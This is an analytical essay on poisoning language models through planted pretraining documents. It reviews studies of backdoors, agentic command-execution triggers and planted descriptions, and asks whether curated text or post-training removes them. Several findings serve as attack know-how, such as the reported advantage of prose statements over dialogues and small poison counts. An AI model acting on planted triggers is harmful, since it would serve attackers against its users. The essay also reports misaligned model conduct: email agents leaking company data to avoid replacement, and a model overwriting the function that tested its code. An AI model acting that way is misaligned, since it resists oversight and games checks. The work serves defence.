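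An earlier post on *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* points out that the other personas in the corpus are still in the model. If a user can easily steer towards one of them, the quality of the intended persona matters less than how strongly it is tied to the assistant. The researchers write that they have no good answer yet. In discussion of the post, they and others suggested watching the model's internal activity for signs that a different persona has taken over. This would help against a planted behaviour only if the behaviour belongs to a recognisably different persona, and an attacker would prefer it to count as a trait of the assistant itself.

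### Explaining the training examples in advance

*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li and colleagues, addresses a different weakness of post-training. Examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one motive, so they don't determine which motive the model learns. So before fine-tuning, the researchers train the model on documents that discuss its Model Spec, the developer's written account of how it should behave and why. The documents refer to the model by name, and later training teaches the model that the name is its own.

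Their simplest experiment used two specs that justified the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained them by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. They trained two copies of a Llama base model with 8 billion parameters, each on documents about one spec, and then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese.

The two models ended up with different values. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. None of these subjects appeared in the fine-tuning. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so the documents and the conversations both contributed to the effect. The result held across four training runs.

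Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and has an opportunity to prevent this, for example by leaking company data. The spec they wrote for this test explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They fine-tuned the models on simple one-question conversations without tools or emails. The table shows how often two models took the harmful action.

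| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the amount of fine-tuning needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero without the documents. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the method might add little to the heavy post-training that companies use for reasoning models. The test can't show whether that is true, because a result so close to zero leaves almost no room for the documents to improve it.

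The same paper also compares three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added many detailed subrules. Both longer versions led to less misbehaviour than the bare rules. Adding reasons worked better than adding subrules against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety policies to justify something harmful. On Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. A developer should therefore explain the intended behaviour as well as list it, although the evidence comes from one family of models and one kind of test.

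### The same approach on Gemini

A team at Google DeepMind adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model much more capable than the ones above. The team wrote a short list of good traits and used it to generate documents and chats. The documents, such as blog posts and research papers, were about a world in which Gemini has those traits. In the chats, the assistant showed the traits without mentioning them.

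The team tested the model in situations unlike the training chats, which were single requests for difficult advice. In one test, it played a therapist whose client had escalating delusions. Another gave it strong incentives to break rules at work, and a third threatened its autonomy. In the fourth, another model spent five turns trying to make it violate a given trait. Training on the chats improved the results on all four tests. Midtraining on the documents improved the results on most of them, often adding to the gain from the chats.

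In Gemini, the chats alone had a considerable effect, which counts against the strongest conclusion of Minder and colleagues, that post-training cannot install values the model did not learn in pretraining. But Gemini may have already learned characters with the right traits from its enormous corpus, so that the chats only had to select one, in which case the two results are compatible. A 3-billion-parameter model may have learned fewer such characters.

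The team also spent many weeks on midtraining without a positive result. The training often severely reduced the model's abilities, though this was less of a problem when they started from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant. Early versions could list the intended traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

In another failure, the model learned a behaviour but not when to use it. The team tried to teach it to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, but it began asking about everything, including the sum of one and one. Each example was reasonable, but too few showed requests that the model should simply answer.

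### Planted documents might work the same way

In the cheese experiment, two models had identical fine-tuning but ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents. This should worry anyone who relies on post-training. If a developer's documents can determine how fine-tuning generalises, planted documents might do the same. They would only need to change what the model learns from the developer's examples, not produce the unwanted behaviour on their own. Someone who inspected those examples would find nothing wrong.

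This is an inference, and the amounts of text are very different. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents in their agentic experiments, all just before fine-tuning. An attacker who got 250 comments of 40 words each into a corpus would have planted 10,000 words, scattered through pretraining. The developer's documents would also compete with the planted ones, and no published experiment seems to have given a model two conflicting explanations of the same fine-tuning data. However, the Pangolin experiment showed that a description with a weak effect by itself can determine which behaviour a model learns in later training, at least when the reward favours that behaviour.

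The missing-article test points to the same conclusion. If a trait of the persona can reach the assistant without any examples in fine-tuning, a planted trait might too, provided the model attributes it to the same persona. The articles had an advantage, though, because they appeared in a very large number of reflections.

A small share of clear examples was enough to undo the effect of the charter documents of Baines and colleagues, and the same sensitivity could also help a developer overturn a planted motive. Knowing which examples to add is difficult, because they have to cover a situation in which the planted motive and the intended one lead to different actions.

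A special token also prevents outsiders from speaking as the persona, though they can still describe the assistant. This works as long as the developer's software treats any imitation of the token in web text as ordinary characters. Outsiders could still try to influence the persona indirectly, because the language model that writes the reflections reads the web documents first. The developer would have to check the reflections for this.

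Most planted documents would also get no reflection. The classifier would probably rate a planted description in calm prose as harmless, which would give it roughly a 6% chance of being sampled for a reflection. At that rate, about 15 of 250 planted documents would come with a comment from the persona. The protection would have to come mainly from the model treating the persona as a separate character, and it is unknown how well the model does this for a planted trait.

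Minder and colleagues planned to study poisoning but did not run the experiments. They added test documents, about 0.01% of their training mix, that contained facts about fictional sciences and backdoors tied to unusual prefixes. They attached reflections to varying shares of these documents. They released the documents with the rest of the data and the trained models, so another team could measure, without any pretraining, whether reflections weaken a triggered backdoor or a false belief. Testing a planted description of the assistant would probably take a new training run.

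## Can added descriptions outweigh a poison aimed at one situation?

A developer can add accurate descriptions of the assistant to try to outweigh the ones an attacker has planted. If a poison's strength depends on its share of the training data, each added document weakens it a little. But if its strength depends on the number of planted documents, adding text might not weaken it at all unless that text contradicts what the planted documents say.

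### Share or number?

The largest experiments on this question suggest that a poison's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter or, for some of the smaller ones, half or double that. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to create a simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest one.

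A second backdoor, which switches the model from English to German, gave a similar result. The researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. Increasing the clean data in fine-tuning from 1,000 examples to 100,000 also made little difference.

The likely reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the response. It does have some effect, since further training on clean text slowly weakened the language backdoor. By contrast, all the clean data counteracts a poison meant to shift a model's attitude everywhere. In one attack of this kind, success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, and 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

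A targeted descriptive poison is probably closer to the backdoors, since little else in the corpus concerns the situation it targets. But Souly's planted documents demonstrated a very simple behaviour, while a descriptive poison only describes a behaviour, which may be complicated. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours take more documents, so 250 descriptions may not produce a loyal assistant.

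### When clean data fails to dilute

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, September 2026) suggests that clean data dilutes poison well in some conditions and badly in others. Its mathematical theory describes how much worse a poisoned model becomes at predicting clean text. It does not model whether an attack succeeds, so it applies to a targeted poison only by analogy.

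In their experiments with small language models, the damage roughly followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison rate, and C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Surprisingly, the exponent a was not a whole number. If the trained model changes smoothly as ε grows, a should usually be 2, because the clean model is already at its best and a tiny change from that point does almost no damage. Halving the poison rate would then cut the damage to a quarter.

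The theory derives other exponents by assuming that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information and that the learner caps the influence of any single example. A higher cap preserves more of that information but also gives poisoned examples more influence. The learner estimates many separate quantities, and each training example bears on only one of them.

If every quantity has plenty of clean examples, the poison spreads over all the quantities and the clean examples dilute it everywhere. If each quantity has only a few clean examples, most quantities receive no poison, but those that do have too little clean data to outweigh it. In the second case, lowering the poison rate reduces the number of quantities affected but not how strongly each one is affected.

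The chance of an example larger than t is t^(−q), so extreme examples are rarer when q is larger. With the best choice of cap, the damage grows with the poison rate ε as ε^(2 − 2/q) when clean examples are plentiful and as ε^(q/(q + 2)) when they are scarce. For q = 2 these exponents are 1 and 1/2, so cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 reduces the damage 100-fold when clean examples are plentiful but only 10-fold when they are scarce. When extreme examples are very common (q below about 1.24), cutting the poison rate reduces the damage by a larger factor when clean examples are scarce.

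This theory concerns regression on artificial data, and Halder and colleagues say that its connection to language models rests on hypotheses not yet established. Still, the contrast resembles the defender's problem, since there is plenty of text about whether AI assistants are honest and almost none about how they should judge bids for a particular port.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) does model attack success, in an even simpler setting where a single artificial neuron sorts points into two classes. The attacker controls a fraction π of the examples in one class. As π shrinks, the trigger must be stronger, and therefore more conspicuous, for the attack to succeed. If the neuron can use only fixed features of its input, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). If it can learn a new feature, it learns to detect the trigger, and the required strength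 grows only as π^(−1/4). An attacker with 100 times less poison then needs a trigger about 3 times stronger, instead of 10 times.

Modern networks do learn features, and in tests on image classifiers, feature learning lowered the required strength at every poison level. Seddik and Seddik consider this consistent with Souly's near-constant number of poison samples. It does not fully explain that result, because in their model an attacker who keeps the same trigger still needs the same share of the data, however large the dataset grows.

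### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what these results could mean for added descriptions. Imagine an idealised model that matches frequencies within each situation. It shows the planted behaviour as often as its training text about that situation describes it:

planted ÷ (planted + curated)

Both quantities are in tokens, and "curated" means the developer's added descriptions. The formula ignores everything else in the corpus.

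Suppose an attacker plants 2,500 documents of 200 tokens each in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. That is 500,000 tokens, a poison rate of 0.0005%. If the developer makes curated text 1% of the corpus, it will contain a billion curated tokens, 2,000 times as many as the attacker planted.

If the planted documents make a general claim, such as that the assistant deceives its users, all of the curated text contradicts it, and the idealised model deceives users 0.05% of the time. But if they claim that the assistant favours a certain company when it reviews bids to run a port, and the curated text never mentions such bids, nothing contradicts the claim. The model then favours the company every time. Doubling the curated text would not change this, because none of it applies to that situation.

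The next table shows how the result depends on the amount of curated text about the port bids.

| Curated tokens about the situation | Share of all curated text | Planted behaviour appears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 500,000 | 0.05% | 50% |
| 4.5 million | 0.45% | 10% |
| 49.5 million | 4.95% | 1% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 0.05% |

To hold the behaviour to 1%, the developer has to devote about a twentieth of the billion curated tokens to this one situation, so the full set would protect about twenty situations to that standard.

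### Do real models count like this?

When their training data contradicts itself, very small models come close to preferring each answer as often as it appears in the data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on problems that each appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, so matching frequencies would mean preferring the right answer half the time. Models with 3.5 million to 26 million parameters did no better than that, and one with 86 million reached 59% when the errors were random. The paper raises the possibility that this preference for the truth fails when the errors are consistent with one another, as the claims in a set of planted documents probably would be.

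Larger models also give some text more weight than other text. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that when training texts conflict, models tend to favour those that resemble most of the data, such as formal text with few spelling mistakes. Curated documents might therefore outweigh an equal number of sloppy web comments. But this preference only matters when the two conflict, and the curated text in the port example contains nothing about port bids.

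A more important difference is that real models generalise from one situation to another. Tice's aligned documents lowered misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on questions they did not directly cover. That could not have happened in a model that kept a separate tally for each situation. In that experiment, though, nobody had planted text with the opposite claim about those questions.

A closer parallel is *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), where good and bad training data compete. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. Harmful data like this can cause emergent misalignment, but here the harmless recipes seemed to prevent it. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked 100 times each how to make a quick buck and what to do about boredom on a road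 trip. But 8.7% of answers were misaligned when the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when they asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry.

They also trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But with only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the code. For some questions the rate rose and then fell as the share of insecure code increased, which simple dilution cannot explain.

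Dubiński and colleagues conclude that diluting bad data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. The idealised model predicts this pattern of good behaviour in general and bad behaviour in one kind of situation. The rates of bad behaviour were far below 100%, but the test questions only resembled the bad data, so it is hard to know how much of the shortfall was due to the harmless examples. The experiments used fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour, which made up a much larger share of the data than an outsider could plant in a pretraining corpus. The results make it more plausible that a planted description could survive in one situation, but they don't show that it would.

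### Which planted claims take hold?

The formula favours the attacker by assuming that a model fully adopts any claim that nothing contradicts. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, models usually began to believe a false fact only after one to five million tokens about it. The attacker in the worked example has half a million, so the attack might fail even if the developer did nothing, although the most plausible claims needed less text.

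Plausibility made a big difference to how firmly the model believed a claim. Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 false claims into four groups:

- events after the model's training data ended, which nothing in that data contradicted
- earlier events that the data contradicted, but that could easily have happened
- technical falsehoods that sound right until someone checks them
- claims that contradict basic science or history

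Before training, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the false version of each claim. This probability predicted how firmly the model would later believe the false version, explaining about 60% of the variation on most tests. Claims in the last group remained fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

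More plausible claims were much harder to remove. They mostly persisted when models were told that they had just been trained on something false, and through four turns of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Letting a reasoning model reason for longer did not help either. The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements using the model's internal activity. It worked on most of the claims, but failed on all of those about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events.

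A planted description of how an assistant handles port bids would probably belong in the first group, because nothing in the model's training data contradicts it and companies do sometimes build products that favour a partner. General descriptions of an impartial assistant might help by making it less plausible, even if they don't mention ports. But the training data also contradicted the earlier events in the second group, and models came to believe those claims anyway. Slocum's models reliably resisted only claims that contradicted basic knowledge, so the developer might have to make the assistant's impartiality about as well established as the law of gravity. This is an inference from isolated facts, and Slocum and colleagues caution that values may behave differently.

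### From a claim to a decision

The idealised model also acts on whatever it has learned, which real models often do not do. When Tian and Rizoiu planted false capitals, their models stated the false capital almost every time but acted on it far less often in a game. This gap helps the defender, because an attacker who wants the assistant to favour a company needs it to act on the description.

Planted claims spread more easily in another case from the same study. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts misreported a police statement about legal action against 183 people as 183 arrests for arson. Police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed into a much larger amount of other text. They then gave it twelve prompts, such as requests for a summary or a public briefing on the fires, ten of which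 didn't mention arson. Across three training runs, the model asserted that there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training.

Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. The others told the same story with different numbers. The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out what the model was learning. Passages that described arson arrests produced the false story in 58% of responses, even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages with accurate wording never produced it, even when they gave the wrong number. Curated text would therefore have to contradict the relationship that a planted description asserts, such as the assistant's preference for a company, and correcting only the details around it might achieve little.

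Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether unrelated clean text can remove a planted claim. After planting false capitals in a Qwen model, they continued training it on text that left out the countries concerned. The model then began its answer with the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the true capitals corrected the answers, which fits the idea that text has to address a claim to weaken it.

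Correcting the model's answers did not always repair its decisions. In one version of the experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones. After correction, the model preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time but won only 10.8% of its games, about what random guessing would achieve. An unpoisoned model with the same extra training won 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the corrected model won 82.7%. A developer might therefore do better to include accurate descriptions in the corpus from the start than to add them after finding a problem, although this is a guess based on a few runs with one model.

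### What the added text would have to cover

If a planted claim becomes less effective mainly when other text addresses it, the developer has to anticipate what the attacker might claim. A planted description can refer to the current model, the company that makes it, or a future model that has no name yet. The behaviour it describes can benefit any organisation or person. The attacker can also choose any situation, however unusual, and if that situation depends on a secret password, the developer can't describe it.

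Suppose an assistant could favour any of 10,000 beneficiaries in any of 200 kinds of task, which makes two million combinations. If the developer added one 200-token document for each, they would total 400 million tokens. This fits within the billion tokens of the worked example, but the combination the attacker chose would have 2,500 planted documents and only one from the developer. To match the attacker's 500,000 tokens on every combination, the developer would need a trillion tokens, ten times the whole corpus.

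Documents that deny a claim can also teach a model to believe it. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large Qwen model on documents with false stories, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning an Olympic sprint. Each document began and ended with a detailed warning that the story was false. Belief in the stories still rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, nearly as high as without the warnings (92.4%). When the researchers put the same documents in the prompt instead, the model mostly rejected the stories. Labelling a story as fiction didn't help either. Training on transcripts of bad behaviour taught one model that behaviour even though the transcripts warned against it, but this did not happen in every model tested.

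A developer should therefore not write a story about a disloyal assistant and add a disclaimer. Denials worked much better when they were part of the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win". Belief was then 0% for one claim and 7% for another, where the documents said that an invented man was not a dentist. The model denied that he was one when asked an open question, but still tended to fill in "dentist" when completing a sentence about him. Millions of documents saying that the assistant has no loyalty to some obscure company could create a similar association where none existed.

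One of the researchers has also reported informally that when half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it in this direct way, belief in the more outlandish claims ended up near 0%. It would have been 50% if belief had matched the share of documents asserting the claim. So a direct denial may need less text than the formula suggests, at least when the claim is hard to believe. All of these results come from fine-tuning, and it is unclear how far they hold in pretraining, where models do learn that Harry Potter is fictional.

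The alternative is to teach a principle that covers every case, such as that the assistant judges all bids on their merits, whoever submits them. Models sometimes apply principles to new cases, as in the cheese experiment. The charter documents of Baines and colleagues also had some effect even on clauses that later training never demonstrated.

A model that learns a general principle could still learn a planted description as an exception to it. Someone learning English reads thousands of regular verbs and still learns that the past tense of "go" is "went", because every text uses that form. The model is more likely to apply the principle without exception if the curated text makes clear that exceptions are wrong, explains why, and shows the assistant treating many different companies, officials and customers fairly. These examples should show fair treatment without first describing a loyalty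 in order to deny it.

Researchers could test this by planting the same targeted poison in several copies of a corpus and varying only the curated text. The first copy would have no curated text, and the second would have only descriptions of general good behaviour. The third would have the principle with varied examples that leave out the poisoned situation, and the fourth would cover that situation directly. If a model trained on the third copy did nearly as well as one trained on the fourth, a developer would not need to anticipate the attack. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison.

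Until someone does, a developer could combine the principle with direct coverage of the situations that matter most. A loyalty is most dangerous when its beneficiary could use an AI's help to gain a great deal of power, so the developer could limit the list to certain governments, large companies and their leaders, including the AI developer's own. If the developer accepts a 10% rate in the idealised calculation, a billion tokens would cover about 220 situations. The developer should keep the list private, though an adaptive attacker could guess the obvious entries and choose something else.

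## Does post-training remove what planted descriptions taught?

An attacker can choose a situation that the developer's added descriptions don't cover, so the developer may have to rely on post-training to override the planted text. Post-training has worked well in some experiments and failed almost completely in others. In the experiment most similar to planting descriptions of AI behaviour, plain statements in the pretraining data taught the model a hidden behaviour that survived three stages of clean post-training. However, that behaviour was a single fixed command, and the attack worked well only with far more planted text than an outsider could easily get into a corpus.

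### The first tests from start to finish

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers used to study poisoning mostly by planting text in fine-tuning data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead pretrained models on poisoned text and checked whether the poisoning's effects remained in the finished chatbots. The models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, of which the attacker controlled 0.1%. All were then trained with supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean conversations, including safe answers to harmful requests.

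The researchers tried four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to change the model's beliefs for every user, for example by making it prefer HP printers to Epson ones or think California is larger than Texas.

Every attack except the one on harmful requests survived post-training. Poisoned models wrote gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and this attack still worked at a poison rate of 0.001%. The shifts in beliefs about products and facts also survived. The researchers measured these shifts by checking which of two answers the model assigned a higher probability, so they may be less visible in conversation. Graf and colleagues later found that supervised fine-tuning removed most of a planted brand preference, so a shift that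 survives may also be small.

In the attack on harmful requests, the trigger did not make the finished models measurably less safe. It still changed their answers, which often became incoherent, so post-training had not removed all of the attack's effects. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn behaviour this complicated, and they leave open whether the attack would work on more capable models.

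### Two cases where post-training worked

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, and tested in a separate experiment whether alignment training would remove it. They treated German answers as a stand-in for malicious ones. When they fine-tuned poisoned models with 6.9 billion parameters on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the attack success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the models had first been trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions. The backdoor was harder to remove from GPT-3.5, which had acquired it in fine-tuning. About 100 such question-answer pairs brought the rate below 30%, but it did not reach zero.

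Souly and colleagues describe this data as German questions with English answers and don't mention the trigger, so the models apparently unlearned the behaviour without seeing the trigger again. This is good news for a developer, who won't know the trigger. But the researchers knew what the planted behaviour was, and they trained the models never to answer in German, even when the user writes in German. A developer who doesn't know which company an assistant secretly favours can't write the equivalent examples. The researchers also say they have not tested whether backdoors survive realistic post-training.

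The other success involved descriptions of an assistant. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained pretrained models on synthetic documents about Claude. One set described Claude as always exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, and another described it as never doing so. Neither contained examples of the behaviour.

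To see the full effect of the documents, the researchers first used minimal reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting. The model trained on documents about a cheating Claude then exploited scoring flaws more often, deceived more, and agreed more with users' political views. In 0.03% of coding problems, it overwrote the function that tested its code, which the comparison models never did.

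More realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst behaviour. Overwriting fell to zero, or so close to zero that the difference could be noise. The increase in deception also disappeared, except in one version of the reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning rose slightly (from 0.1% to 1.5%). Milder effects were more persistent. Models that had read about a cheating Claude still exploited flaws slightly more after every kind of post-training, though some of these differences may be noise. The effect on political flattery disappeared after supervised fine-tuning on the company's usual mix of data, but not after the other kinds of post-training.

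More of the documents' influence survived reinforcement learning than supervised fine-tuning. The researchers think this is because supervised fine-tuning trains the model on answers from outside, while reinforcement learning trains it on answers it produces itself. They tested the two methods separately and expect that using both in sequence, as companies do, would remove more of the influence. The influence faded similarly in OpenAI's retest of documents about misaligned AIs.

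A further experiment makes this success less reassuring. Supervised fine-tuning had made reasoning about how to maximise reward rare in all the models. They all began to cheat more during later reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned as much reward as honest work, but the model that had read about a cheating Claude reasoned about maximising reward much more often than the others. The documents still influenced what it learned, although their effect had been hard to see after fine-tuning. The Pangolin descriptions had a similar delayed effect.

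This study had no attacker, and its documents described Claude's general behaviour, without a trigger. At the end of pretraining, the models were trained on about 150 million tokens describing a Claude that cheats, repeated three times.

### A hidden rule in ordinary prose

The closest test of a descriptive poison is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026. Hu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the reward-hacking study, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text each. They then turned the models into agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run one fixed command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker can change that script at any time, so a single memorised command can do many kinds of damage.

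They used two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which would appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help.

For each trigger, the researchers compared two kinds of planted text. One was example dialogues in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. The other was ordinary prose stating the rule that links the trigger to the command. The prose resembles a descriptive poison more closely, although it describes one fixed response rather than a general trait such as loyalty.

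The post-training was clean and fairly thorough for such small models. Supervised fine-tuning used about 130,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks and half general conversation and reasoning, plus 15,000 safety examples. The models then went through preference training on about 9,000 safety comparisons, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The table shows the attack success rate for the 4-billion-parameter model at a poison rate of 0.1%, averaged over three complete training runs.

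| Trigger | Planted text | Attempts per prompt | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | Statements | 32 | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path | Statements | 1 | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| File path | Dialogues | 32 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | Statements | 32 | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
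| Rare string | Statements | 1 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | Dialogues | 32 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

With the file-path trigger, the finished agent ran the attacker's command about half the time on a single attempt. Post-training brought out the behaviour rather than removing it. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model seldom produced the command because it had not yet learned the chat format in which the agent receives its requests. Supervised fine-tuning taught it that format, which allowed it to act on what it had learned from the planted text. The later stages hardly changed the result.

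The rare string worked less well. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, a single-attempt rate of 1.8% would give at least one success in 32 attempts on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts and in some of the training runs.

Several controls support the conclusion that the planted text caused the behaviour. Models trained without that text never ran the command. After post-training, the poisoned models ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger, and they scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that appeared nowhere in the planted text, so the model had learned the general pattern.

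The attack succeeded more often in larger models. For statements with the file-path trigger, the final success rate with 32 attempts was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Results varied widely between runs of the same experiment, from 24% to 84% in the middle-sized model. Hu and colleagues see no sign that the rise is levelling off and expect commercial-scale models to be at least as vulnerable, but results from three model sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, are weak evidence for that prediction.

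### How much planted text the attack needed

A poison rate of 0.1% meant about half a million documents here. Based on Graf and colleagues' estimate for comment sections, an attacker would need about 380 million attempts to get that many into a corpus. There may be easier routes, but planting half a million documents is very different from planting 250.

Hu and colleagues also tried planting documents at lower rates, with one training run each because of the cost. For the rare string in the largest model, the final success rate with 32 attempts was 20.0% at the full planting rate, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. They attribute the difference between the last two to noise. With a single attempt, those two success rates were 0.04% and 0.07%.

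The run with 2,500 documents has the same poison rate as the earlier example about port bids. In that example, the idealised model always showed a planted behaviour that nothing contradicted, but the real agent showed this one on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts. The lack of contradiction was not enough to make the agent follow this rule consistently, at least with a rare trigger and a model this small.

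In five further runs, Hu's team planted 250 documents in the training data of models of various sizes, using one of the two triggers in each run. None of the finished agents ever ran the command. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant their gibberish backdoor, so planting a command that survives post-training probably takes more. But Hu's team did not test any amount between 250 documents and the full rate for the most dangerous combination, the largest model with the file-path trigger, so it is unclear how little planted text would make that attack work.

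The researchers planted only one fixed command, and they say it remains open whether more complicated behaviour, such as inserting a different security hole into each program, would last too. Favouring one company in many kinds of decision would be similarly complicated. They also left out midtraining, a late stage of training on selected, high-quality text, so their results don't show whether it would weaken the poison.

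### A pattern or a belief?

Statements outlasted dialogues by a wide margin, which is surprising because the dialogues look much more like what the agent does in use. Hu and colleagues hypothesize that dialogues teach the model a response pattern, which clean post-training, also mostly dialogues, may overwrite by practising different responses in similar situations. They suggest that statements instead teach the model a belief about what a certain situation requires. Clean examples show the agent how to use its tools but never contradict that belief, so the agent can still act on it afterwards.

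This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that it is hard to argue a model out of plausible false beliefs. But Hu's team did not measure the belief separately, for example by asking the agent what it should do when such a path appears. The two kinds of planted text also differed in ways other than whether they stated or demonstrated the rule, so the comparison can't show that belief caused the difference.

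Zhang and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the hypothesis. All four of their attacks used dialogues, and three survived post-training. One of the three shifted the model's beliefs about products and facts, so dialogues can apparently plant something that lasts, whether it counts as a belief or a pattern. Perhaps training on enough conversations that favor HP also teaches a model that HP is better. If so, the form of the planted text matters less than what the model learns from it.

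Even when a belief survives post-training, it doesn't always control behaviour. A few contrary examples made Baines and colleagues' model mostly stop following its charter, although it still endorsed the charter when asked. A developer might also be able to override a planted belief with examples from the right situation.

The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* failed to break the link that models already make between reward hacking and being misaligned. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, which it had no reason to connect before. When the model later learned to hack, it adopted those views. Documents can therefore steer later training when they add a new association, but do so unreliably when they must replace an old one. A planted claim about an obscure situation would usually add a new association, which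 favours the attacker.

### Did the clean training reach the planted behaviour?

Another possible explanation is that post-training removes planted behaviour when the training data covers the situation in which the behaviour appears. The next table compares that coverage across the cases. Judging by the researchers' descriptions, none of the clean data contained a trigger.

| Planted behaviour | What the clean training practised | What remained |
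|---|---|---|
| Answering in German after a trigger (Souly) | Answering German questions in English | Almost nothing |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger (Zhang) | Safe answers to harmful requests | No measurable loss of safety |
| Deception and overwriting tests (Hu, Wright) | Being helpful, honest and harmless | Almost nothing |
| Preferring one product to another (Zhang) | General conversation and safety | A consistent bias |
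| Writing gibberish after a trigger (Zhang) | General conversation and safety | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
| Running a command when a file path appears (Hu) | Command-line tasks, conversation and safety | 92.7% with 32 attempts |

The first three cases fit the explanation well, and so does the product preference, since general conversations rarely compare printers. The last two fit less easily. Every clean conversation trains the model to answer coherently, yet the gibberish persisted. Hu's agents were trained on tens of thousands of command-line tasks and still ran the attacker's command.

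The difference may arise because a training example changes a model only to the extent that the model would have predicted something else. Without the trigger, a poisoned model already answers coherently, so training it on coherent answers does little to change what it does after the trigger. But a model without safety training complies with many harmful requests even without a trigger, so training it to refuse weakens a general tendency to comply, which the backdoor also relies on. Similarly, a model would normally answer a German question in German, so Souly's examples weakened its tendency to write German at all. The documents about a cheating Claude had no trigger, so the behaviour could appear during ordinary training and be corrected.

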